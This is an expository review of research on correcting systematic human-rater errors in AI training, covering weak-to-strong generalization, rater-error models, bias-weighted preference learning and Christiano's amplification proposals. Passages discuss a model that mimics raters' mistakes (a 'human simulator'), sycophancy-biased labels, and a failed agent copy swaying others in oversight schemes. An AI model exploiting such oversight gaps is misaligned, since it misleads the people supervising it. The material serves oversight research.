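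A more capable student can still rely on a shortcut less than its teacher does. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers that have learned shortcuts, such as recognising cows partly by the pasture behind them. In theory, a student with enough labels always improves on such a teacher if unusual cases, like cows in a desert, are equally common in the teacher's and the student's training data. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels. Experiments on four image datasets matched the theory. When the teacher had learned a shortcut from unbalanced images, giving the student a more balanced set reduced its advantage over the teacher, probably because the balanced set contained more of the images that the teacher mislabels. A company that collects extra examples of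 a difficult case and sends them to the same biased raters could run into the same problem. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about raised average accuracy for 67 of 70 combinations of models and settings.

### More capable students and more data

The main objection to this view is that it relies on the model failing to fit its raters' errors. A more capable model can represent more kinds of error, and a larger dataset makes it more likely to learn them. If a model improves on its raters only because it can't yet predict their mistakes, the advantage could disappear as models get better.

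One reply is to use so few labels that the model can recognise a familiar task but can't learn the raters' mistakes. This works less well for tasks the model doesn't know, or for subtle preferences that a few dozen examples can't specify.

Stopping training earlier can also help. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small image-recognition network and finds that, when data is plentiful, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training and can get worse if training continues. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) proves that, in a different kind of network, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.1 would produce a student with an error of 0.01. The stopping time helps determine whether the student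 gets this large gain, a smaller one or none. Moniri and Hassani add that too much training on the teacher's labels can make a student forget what it learned in pretraining.

But a developer has to know when to stop training, and the raters' labels can't show when. As a student starts to copy the raters' mistakes, it agrees with their labels more often, so it appears to be improving when measured against them. Li and Cai prove a general version of this problem. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical but the correct labels differ. Learning from a particular teacher makes the student better than that teacher in one situation and worse in the other. No procedure can distinguish the two situations without any correct labels.

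### A small set of carefully checked labels

The remaining reply is to collect some labels that are almost certainly right. A developer could choose 10,000 comparisons and have several people check each one without time pressure, instead of rushing raters through ten million. The developer could train on these labels alone, or use them to correct a model trained on rushed labels and to decide when to stop training it.

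Li and Cai's results suggest that the checked set can sometimes be small. When a developer is deciding how much to trust each of several teachers, the number of correct labels needed depends mainly on how many differences between the teachers remain unresolved, not on how many features the student has. Five teachers have at most four such differences.

Mallen and Belrose measured the trade-off between label quality and quantity by setting an imaginary price of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a label from a small language model. They trained Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels first and the correct ones afterwards. With $65 to spend, the best choice was to buy only cheap labels, which gave 70% accuracy. With $257, the best mix was about nine-tenths cheap labels and gave 77%. With $4,097, the best choice was to buy only correct labels, which gave 87%. Cheap labels were useful mainly when the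 developer couldn't afford enough correct ones. However, the small model's mistakes may not resemble people's, so these figures don't show how many checked labels it would take to correct an error that most raters share.

A checked set also has to include questions that raters get wrong. If a mistake affects one question in a thousand, a random set of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it, while a set of 10,000 would contain about ten. Correct labels on easy questions may not help with harder ones either, since a human simulator would match those labels as well as a model that reports the truth.

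Careful checking works best against errors that raters make because they rush or don't follow instructions. It does much less for raters who are wrongly sure that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, unless they look it up. For the hardest questions that developers want models to answer, there may be no source where raters can look up the answer.

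## The view that rater errors can be modelled and corrected

When nobody can look up the right answer, a developer can still study the raters. A rating is imperfect evidence of the truth, and a developer who knows how a rater errs can allow for those errors. Suppose a rater approves every accurate summary but also half of the inaccurate ones. If half of all summaries are accurate, an approval makes it 67% likely that the summary is accurate, and a rejection makes it certain that it isn't. A rater who got every yes-or-no question wrong would be as informative as one who got them all right, because a developer who knew this could reverse the answers. However, it is hard to identify a rater's errors without already having the right answers.

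### Estimating errors from disagreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a method for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. The method describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each rating for each true answer. It starts from a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates every rater's matrix as if the guess were correct. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the notation of *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the best answer c maximizes ln P(c) plus the sum, over raters, of ln P(that rater's rating | c).

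A developer can estimate raters' accuracy from how often they agree. In a small example, three raters answer many yes-or-no questions. The first and second agree on 74% of them, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. If their errors are independent and equally likely whichever answer is correct, two raters agree at a rate of (1 + u₁u₂)/2, where u is twice a rater's accuracy minus one. The three products of u are therefore 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so the first rater's u is √(0.48 × 0.16/0.12) = 0.8. The first rater is then 90% accurate, and the others are 80% and 60% accurate. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so the developer has to assume that raters are usually right.

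The method also assumes that, for a given right answer, one rater's mistake says nothing about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption, and accepts that it simplifies reality. Here is what happens when three raters out of four believe that a country's most famous city is its capital:

| Is this the capital? | Right answer | Raters 1–3 | Rater 4 | Method's answer |
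| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney, Australia | no | yes | no | yes |
| Istanbul, Turkey | no | yes | no | yes |
| Rio de Janeiro, Brazil | no | yes | no | yes |
| Paris, France | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cairo, Egypt | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lyon, France | no | no | no | no |

The first three raters always agree, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and the fourth rater's at 50%. In fact, the first three are 50% accurate and the fourth is 100% accurate. Hiring more people like the first three would only increase the statistical confidence in these wrong estimates.

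*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a method which assumes judges are independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. In the paper's example, an annotator prefers the longer of two chatbot answers, and the developer asks further judges whether that label is right. Suppose a correct label passes 80% of these checks, and the judges share a bias towards length strong enough that a wrong label also passes 80%. A developer who assumes that judges are independent and 80% accurate multiplies the odds that the label is correct by four after each pass. Starting from even odds, five passes in a row give 1,024 to 1. But with biased judges, a wrong label would pass all five checks equally often, so the passes can't distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that the judges' bias favours.

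Asking a judge for a fresh label can separate the two explanations, if the bias affects labelling differently from checking an existing label. Yang and colleagues built a system that tracks both explanations and chooses which check to request next. Where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it cut the combined cost of checks and mistakes by an average of 4.65%, compared with a system that estimated correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and the system needs a list of possible biases and estimates of their strength at the start.

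Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared error matters when language models act as the judges. Nine models from seven families answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine worth about

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

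independent judges. An unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% for independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method reached 70.7% accuracy on this dataset, slightly below the 72.0% of a plain majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on another dataset, with 89.5% against 88.7%.

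By Kohli's measure, human panels were roughly twice as independent as the models. That comparison probably overstates human independence, because the majority answer among 100 people was treated as the right one. If most of them made the same mistake on a question, the measure would count that mistake as correct.

### Borrowing from exam marking

Testing companies have long had to correct for harsh and lenient examiners. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish propose using the same statistical models in AI evaluation. Theirs estimates the odds that a rater gives a mark m instead of the mark below it:

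ln(P(m)/P(m − 1)) = q − d − s − tₘ.

Here q is the quality of the summary, d is the difficulty of the criterion, s is the rater's severity, and tₘ is that rater's threshold for the step up to mark m. A rater whose severity is one point higher than another's has about 2.7 times lower odds of giving the higher mark. The thresholds show whether a rater avoids the ends of the scale.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a model of rater error to the 15 raters of OpenAI's news summaries, who had scored summaries from 19 sources. T5, which had learned from human-written summaries, had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the correction, two systems that OpenAI had trained with human feedback ranked first, ahead of the human-written summaries. One of the two had been scored by severe raters who kept to the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof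 of concept. They had to fit the model to each source separately, which makes the new ranking less certain.

Raters also need to mark some of the same material. If one group marks only summaries that nobody else sees, the model can't distinguish a harsh group from a bad batch. Even with plenty of overlap, the model measures severity only relative to other raters, because adding one point to every rater's s and to every q leaves the predictions unchanged. If all the raters give higher marks to confident prose, the model estimates a higher q for confident summaries.

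### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues look for signs of bias in each choice, so their method doesn't depend on raters disagreeing with one another. A language model reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's pick, and estimates the probability D that the pick reflects a cognitive bias. The developer then sets the β of the standard preference formula separately for each comparison:

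β = logistic(k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β fell sharply, from 0.95 for a pick with D = 0.3 to 0.05 for a pick with D = 0.5.

The detector assesses the rater's answer as well as the question, so a rater who resists the trap in the Linda problem keeps full weight. When Horter and colleagues used only the detector's assessment of whether the question invited bias, accuracy on the smaller dataset fell to 9.4%, about the same as with no correction.

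The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger one, CogBias, has about 30,000 cases on 30 biases. They left out one of these, stereotyping, because it is a social bias. They turned each case into a choice between the correct answer and the answer a biased person would give. By default, they labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model, Mistral-7B.

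On CogBias, Mistral-7B chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training. Afterwards its accuracy depended on the mix of labels and on how they had set β:

| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the 3:1 case, a quarter of the labels were correct, but the model trained with a fixed β answered correctly less than 2% of the time, so training greatly amplified the raters' majority. Other fixed values of β did no better, and neither did random ones. On BRU, the varied β gave 49.2% correct answers, compared with 9–10% for a fixed one. It also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but that difference could be chance because there were only 21 test questions.

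The method needs some correct labels. Suppose the reward model currently gives both answers to a question the same score. Each comparison then raises the chosen answer's score in proportion to β. With three biased picks for every correct one, the correct answer ends up ahead only if the correct pick's β is more than three times that of each biased pick. If every rater picks the wrong answer, a small β makes its score rise less, but no positive β can make it fall. The reward model would have to learn the right answer from other questions. A confusion matrix doesn't have this limit, since it can count the vote of a rater who is usually wrong about something as evidence for the opposite answer. But if the diagnosis is mistaken, reversing a vote does more damage than ignoring it.

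The results also depend heavily on the detector. For CogBias, it was a small language model that consistently mistook the correct answer for the biased one on some biases. Horter and colleagues used 20 checked examples per bias, or 580 in all, to find these biases and reverse the detector's labels on them. After this correction, the detector identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. Varying β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the detector was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point on the four where it was less than 55% accurate.

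Horter and colleagues added random noise to the detector's scores and found that the weights still did more good than harm when its accuracy fell to 57%. Random noise is easier to tolerate than a mistake the detector shares with the raters, which would give the wrong picks a low D and leave them at nearly full weight. Detectors could easily share raters' mistakes, since language models learn from human writing and, as judges, have shown a stronger preference for long answers than people do. Horter and colleagues expect detectors to cope because models have read about cognitive biases, and recognising a bias may be easier than avoiding it. That is plausible for the gambler's fallacy, which has a large literature, but less so for mistakes that nobody has described. The labels in these experiments also came from the datasets' own answers, so the method has not yet been tested on the messier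 errors of real raters.

### Tracing harmful labels with a few expert ones

Instead of asking a model which labels look biased, a developer can ask which labels make the reward model worse at matching experts. The direct way to find out would be to retrain it once without each label. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use a shortcut from statistics. An influence function estimates how the penalty on a small trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

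influence = −gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the penalty on label i with respect to the reward model's parameters, gᵥ is the same gradient for the trusted set, and H describes the curvature of the training penalty. A positive influence means the label makes the model worse on the trusted set.

Researchers tested this on 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, flipping some labels to favour longer answers (6.56% of them) or, in a second test, more sycophantic ones (4.17%). Given a flipped label and an untouched one, the method ranked the flipped label as more harmful 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy. It was also better at finding the flipped labels than GPT-4o, which had to judge them by reading the answers. The method worked with trusted sets of about 50 comparisons.

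The method also found errors in the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. They judged another 38 of the suspect labels to be correct, so flipping all 100 would remove 47 errors and introduce 38. A person should check each flagged label before it is changed.

Detecting length bias required a trusted set of comparisons in which the better answer was also concise, so a developer has to suspect a particular bias before building the set. A set from another source worked much less well, scoring 62% where guessing gives 50%. People judged the flagged labels, so the count of 47 would leave out any error that these reviewers shared with the original raters.

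### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

All these methods rely on something besides the ratings, such as an assumption of independence, a detector or a trusted set. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is unavoidable. They model a person as a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

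Suppose raters usually pick the longer of two answers. They may want correct answers and mistake length for quality, they may simply like long answers and be good at choosing them, or they may want short answers and nearly always choose wrongly. All three explanations predict the same choices. In fact, any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. More observations don't help, since this is true even for an observer who can already predict everything the rater will do.

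Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. By that measure, the third account is almost as simple as the true one, although it sounds contrived. It only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner, which leaves the behaviour unchanged.

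Other wrong accounts may be shorter than the true one. On one, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. On another, the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour, which any correct account must also be able to produce. The true account also has to separate wants from mistakes, down to details such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these wrong accounts are close to the shortest possible, given a programming language that can briefly express the simple operations involved, but their argument that the true account is longer is informal.

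The flattery example contains the same ambiguity. Raters' choices determine the sum r + bF, an answer's quality plus a bonus for flattery, but not how much of it is quality. Raters may be falling for flattery, or they may think that a pleasant tone makes an answer slightly better. A company that subtracts the bonus has decided that it is an error. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions risk being paternalistic, and defend theirs by saying that they discount only biases that psychologists have documented over many years.

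### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the task can be done. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about both. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two possible assumptions. The first is that people are close to rational, which rules out raters who always get the opposite of what they want. The second is that the observer already knows what people want in some tasks and can learn their biases from those tasks.

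The experiments used simulated agents that crossed a grid towards rewards, with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. A learner inferred the agents' rewards from their behaviour and planned routes based on those inferences. When it knew the rewards in 7,000 tasks and had to infer them in another 1,000, its routes collected about 90% of the possible reward. When it knew no rewards but initially assumed the agents were near-rational, it collected about 86%. A learner that treated every agent as rational apart from random noise collected 80%, and one that treated them all as perfectly rational collected 67%. With neither known rewards nor the initial assumption of near-rationality, the learner collected less than 3%, which is consistent with the impossibility argument.

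The learner's flexibility reduced its performance, because its neural network could only approximate planning. For an agent with no biases, the learner earned about 87%, while an exact model of the agent earned 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that a practical system would probably need to combine learning with known facts about human bias.

Those facts may not have to be precise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in similar simulations that treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour. But a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noise. This suggests that a company that knows its raters favour longer answers could gain from even a rough correction.

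They also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged in the same way whatever speed they preferred, but short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake. Watching a short-sighted driver supplied about half the information needed to identify which of four preferences the driver had, while watching a far-sighted one supplied almost none. The observer needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from this.

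A comparison that experts have checked is the equivalent, for raters, of a task with known rewards. If experts find enough pairs in which a flattering answer and a plain one are equally good, the developer can estimate b from the raters' choices and subtract it from the reward of every flattering answer.

This only works if raters make the same error on the questions that experts haven't checked. Shah and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and call it very strong. Assuming the same error is particularly doubtful when the checked questions are easier than the rest. If raters judge answers by their length mainly when the questions are about long contracts, a correction based on short factual questions would be far too small for the contract questions. Experts would also find the answers to those questions the hardest to check.

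## The view that splitting tasks and repeating answers makes human judgement reliable

Long contracts are hard to check, so a developer might split a question about a 100-clause lease into 100 questions about one clause each and never show a rater the whole lease. Raters sometimes make mistakes even on a single clause, so the developer asks several people each question and takes a vote. Splitting creates more chances for error, but the vote can make up for that if the errors are random. Christiano, who proposed the best-known version of this method, recognised early that systematic errors would need a different remedy.

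### How iterated amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the method iterated amplification. It involves a human expert, H, and a model, X, which starts out answering at random. Training repeats five steps:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H may then ask more of them.
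3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains on the original question and H's final answer, and so learns to give that answer directly.
5. The improved X becomes H's assistant in the next round.

In the first round the copies of X are useless, so H can only answer questions a person could answer alone. X learns those easy answers, and H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones. To compare two designs for a transit system, H might ask about cost and usefulness separately, and a later round could build on answers about single routes or maintenance. The split doesn't have to be efficient, as long as H and several copies of X together do better than one copy. Nobody supplies a correct answer at any stage, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the results.

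Consulting the person, H, at every step would cost too much, so the researchers train a second model, H′, to predict H's decisions. H′ then produces most of the training data in H's place.

In the 2018 experiments, the researchers used a short program instead of a person as H and chose five algorithmic tasks. In one task, a list gives the successor of each of 64 items, and the question is which item comes k steps after a given one. The program splits 2k steps into two sets of k steps. It looks up single steps in the list and always gets them right. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. These results show that the cycle can work when H makes no mistakes, but they don't show what happens when H makes some.

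Even when H made no mistakes, a little accuracy was lost at each stage. X was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at a given depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct answers from X to answer each question.

### People consulting copies of themselves

Christiano had described an ideal version of the process in January 2016. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), he imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Iterated amplification is an attempt to train a single model to answer as this tree of people would.

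If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the tree never produces an answer. It can finish if each Hugh answers what he can and passes on only smaller questions. When questions lead back to one another, the definition may allow several outcomes. One commenter imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Every copy would then predict the others perfectly, and they would all be wrong. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out such outcomes.

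The commenter also asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that they could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people were less optimistic. The full tree would take 1 + 10 + … + 10⁹ ≈ 1.1 billion person-days, or about three million years of work. In a later essay, he supposed that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. At that rate, a tree of this size would include about 1,100 such days.

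### What the method needs from people

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explicitly assumes that a person can split a task into clear smaller parts and can do very small tasks unaided. In its example, someone splits the task of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. At the lowest level, the person only has to judge whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

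The method also requires people to follow their instructions at every node of the tree. Someone at the top who ignores the subanswers and goes with a hunch wastes all the work below. Finally, people must not all fail on the same questions, or repeating the questions won't help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that amplification, debate and similar methods all "bottom out in a human whose judgement can fail".

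Christiano and colleagues find the assumption about splitting plausible because organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of X would have no office politics or conflicting incentives. Critics who have worked in large organisations reply that incentives aren't the main difficulty. People rarely find a clean way to divide a problem that nobody has divided before. A manager who knows nothing about a subject also can't tell which specialist is right, or which adviser to trust about specialists, and more layers of delegation don't change that.

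### Voting against random failures

Splitting turns a 1% failure rate into almost 10% when a whole needs all ten of its parts, and after a few rounds failure would be nearly certain. In October 2016, Christiano proposed to offset this with reliability amplification. Three copies of an agent discuss a decision and each suggests an action. Each copy then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the group picks at random from those with the most votes. If one copy has failed, the other two can outvote it. With independent failures at rate ε, at least two of the three fail with probability

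3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

For ε = 1% this is about 0.03%. If a task has ten parts and each is settled by such a vote, the whole task fails about 0.3% of the time instead of 10%.

The benefit depends on the initial failure rate. Suppose each round decides each of ten parts by a vote of three and passes the result to the next round. A failure rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two, but a rate of 5% rises to 7%, then 13%, then 39%. The break-even point is about 3.5%. Christiano similarly argues that if voting reduces the rate from ε to the order of ε² and splitting only multiplies it by a constant, combining them works for small enough ε.

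He treats ε² as roughly the best case, because agents don't always have a single right answer to agree on. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks among them at random. Three copies will nearly always suggest three different answers. Unless the copies can recognise one another's good answers, voting won't bring the failure rate below 1%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a related result for reasoning in steps. More attempts raise the chance that at least one produces a useful step, but the system also needs a better-than-chance way of identifying that step.

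Long plans make agreement harder. If three copies each have a good plan, choosing one copy's first move commits the group to a plan that only that copy fully understands, and the other two can't carry on if that copy fails later. Christiano therefore requires the copies to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

He also requires the copies to have roughly balanced abilities. One failed copy that is much cleverer than the other two could persuade them, or steer the choice between their suggestions towards the one with a flaw they can't see. With three copies and a 1% failure rate, at least one copy has failed about 3% of the time, so a group that one failed copy can sway could be less safe than a single agent.

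Voting can be extremely effective when the conditions hold. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small language model on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned a single move with the resulting position. The system kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with one wrong answer, it wins with probability

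1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The model's error rate was around one in a thousand, so without voting it would make about a thousand wrong moves in a million. With k = 3, the formula predicts one wrong choice in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing all million moves without error. The system solved the puzzle with no errors.

A few moves still had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these repeated errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. There might be similar signs when a person's attention lapses, but this kind of filter would miss the error of a rater who sincerely believes that Philadelphia is a capital, because that rater will answer briefly and in the right format.

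### Questions that the agent usually gets wrong

Like the panel of art professionals, copies that are usually wrong about a question do worse when they vote. If each copy fails 70% of the time, three copies fail together 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78% of the time, and further votes make it worse:

| One copy fails | Three copies fail | Eleven copies fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.03% | almost never |
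| 20% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% |

An average over many questions can hide this. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time on 98% of its questions and 70% of the time on the other 2%, for an overall failure rate of 2.4%. A majority vote among three voters reduces that to 1.6%, but eleven voters raise it to 1.8%. With unlimited voters it settles at 2%, because the group then fails on exactly the 2% of questions where each voter is usually wrong. The Hanoi system would have had the same problem if, on even one move, the right answer had a 30% chance and a single wrong answer had 70%. Requiring a three-vote lead would then have selected the wrong answer 93% of the time.

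A commenter raised this objection to reliability amplification, which assumes that failure is unlikely on every input. Christiano leaves inputs that violate this assumption to a separate proposal, security amplification.

### Making bad inputs harder to find

Christiano uses "attack" to mean any situation that makes an agent fail consistently, such as a trick, a threat or an unreasonably persuasive argument. He expects every person to be vulnerable to some attacks, and a model that imitates the person to inherit those vulnerabilities. Security amplification aims to combine agents into a group that is harder to attack than any member, without trying to list and repair each weakness. It aims to repeat this process until nobody could find an attack with the resources available.

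His candidate method, meta-execution, keeps any one person from seeing the whole input. Suppose somebody fails whenever they read the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy of that person sees the word "solitaire" and another sees "playing". A third handles "the sentence with this list of words" and can question the copies that hold the words. The group may work out what the sentence means without any member reading the phrase. An attacker would have to get the group itself to produce the phrase, even though its members deliberately vary their wording.

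For this to work, splitting has to produce questions too simple to contain an attack. Christiano measures a question's complexity as k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the chance that a person asked for a random question would come up with Q. Half the time, he supposes, the person picks a random large question, splits it into N parts and returns one part at random. "When did this event happen?" could be a part of many questions about causes and consequences. If M equally likely large questions lead to the same part, then

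μ(part) ≥ M × μ(large question)/(2N).

Under this definition, a part is simpler than the large question if the number of large questions that lead to it is more than twice the number of parts. With 16 parts, at least 33 large questions must lead to each part, so the part must leave out a little over five bits of information about which large question it came from. Christiano doubted this was the right definition and hoped for a better one.

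He would feel fairly safe relying on a set of 10⁸ possible questions, because people could test about that many for attacks, but not on a set of 10³⁰. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ two-word phrases, so with a set that small, each person in the tree would see very little at a time.

Security amplification also needs a starting agent that is already hard to attack. Christiano accepts that it probably can't help someone who fails at a phrase as common as "one more". Many systematic rater errors also occur on ordinary inputs. For example, a rater may wrongly answer yes to "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" A good split would avoid the mistake by asking where the state legislature meets, but a rater who feels sure of the answer has no reason to split the question.

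The proposal also has a narrower purpose, because Christiano mostly uses "failure" to mean that an agent stops being corrigible, his word for cooperating honestly with people and letting them correct it. He expects a corrigible system to get facts wrong and hopes that people and the system will correct these errors together. Ranking the dangers this way is reasonable, but it means that neither kind of amplification deals directly with a false belief that most raters share.

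Christiano later added a note to the proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own.

### What people can't see from a small part

In March 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, lists some possible dealbreakers. One is that amplification may magnify certain hard-to-control errors. Another is that some important parts of human thought may be too big to learn safely and impossible to split.

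Wei Dai develops the second worry in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, which won $5,000. Dai starts with the example of a good translator, who relies on knowledge that works only on whole sentences and that the translator can't put into words. Nobody in the tree can use that knowledge if each person sees only a fragment. Dai argues that the same is true of understanding what a user means and judging what would help. Sentences are often ambiguous in ways that only someone with a deep grasp of the language notices, so people who each see a fragment will read requests too literally without realising it. Consulting outside experts doesn't solve the problem, because experts who see large pieces are again exposed to attacks, and those who see only small pieces can't use the knowledge either.

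Christiano replied that misreading a request is a failure of competence, which a system can survive if it stays corrigible. He agreed that Dai's concern bears on whether the system would be competent enough. If Dai is right, splitting introduces a new systematic error, because every copy in the tree lacks the same context.

Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that people who each do only small, innocent tasks can together produce something unsafe. He suspected that any version of meta-execution useful enough to answer general questions could also run any computer program written into its input. An attacker could then make the group compute and output anything. Limiting what each member sees might even help the attacker, because nobody would see enough to recognise the program.

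The remaining $2,000 went to William Saunders, who explained that much depends on how much information each person sees. People who can read whole documents bring common sense to the task, but one corrupted person could corrupt the others. People restricted to a small set of possible inputs are easier to protect. However, a developer could replace such a person with a lookup table of their answers, so somebody has to work out beforehand what reasoning the table should implement. The hopes for safety and for common sense therefore apply to different versions of the method.

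In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers composed from the models' own answers to smaller questions, and one of their tasks provides a simple counterpart to Dai's objection. The task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Splitting 0111111200 in the middle gives 01111, with a run of four 1s, and 11200, with runs of two. Even when both halves are answered correctly, the composed answer is four, while the true answer is six. Filtering out strings with a run across the join removed the wrong labels, but it also left the model with no examples of longer runs. In tests, its accuracy fell almost to zero when the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either half.

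### When raters ignore their instructions

Suppose a company asks raters to read each clause of a lease carefully, and on 1% of clauses they answer without reading. If these lapses are independent, a tree with 100 leaves contains at least one with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

People also split the tasks and combine the answers. With ten branches at each node, the tree has 111 nodes in all, and the chance that someone ignores the instructions on at least one of them is 67%.

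Whether one bad leaf spoils the final answer depends on how the tree combines its leaves:

| Question about the lease | How the leaves combine | When one wrong leaf spoils the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do the charges add up to? | Add the amounts | Always, unless another error cancels it |
| Does any clause forbid subletting? | Yes if any leaf is yes | If it hides the only yes, or adds a false one |
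| Do most clauses favour the landlord? | Count the leaves | Only if the count is close |

The direction of the error matters too. Suppose raters who don't read a clause always answer that it doesn't forbid subletting. If exactly one clause in the lease forbids it, the tree goes wrong only when the rater skips that clause, which happens 1% of the time. If raters instead answer, to be on the safe side, that a clause they skipped does forbid subletting, the tree has a 63% chance of being wrong about any lease that allows it. A company that measures only the rate of non-compliance therefore can't know whether it will do little harm or a lot.

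The 63% figure also depends on how the lapses are spread. Shin and colleagues give limits that don't require independence. If an error in any part always reaches the whole, the whole's failure rate is at least that of its worst part and at most the sum of the parts' rates. With 100 leaves that each fail 1% of the time, the whole can fail anywhere from 1% to 100% of the time. The rate is 1% if raters skip every clause of one lease in a hundred, and 100% if they skip exactly one clause in every lease.

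If three raters judge each clause and their lapses are independent, the failure rate per leaf falls to 0.03%, and only 2.9% of trees contain a bad leaf. But people usually skip reading for a reason. If all three raters skip clauses that run over a page, they skip the same ones and the vote changes nothing. Splitting the long clause further might work, because people will readily read a single sentence. This is probably the best argument that decomposition can fix non-compliance. But the person one level up has to notice that the clause is too long and split it, which is also tedious work.

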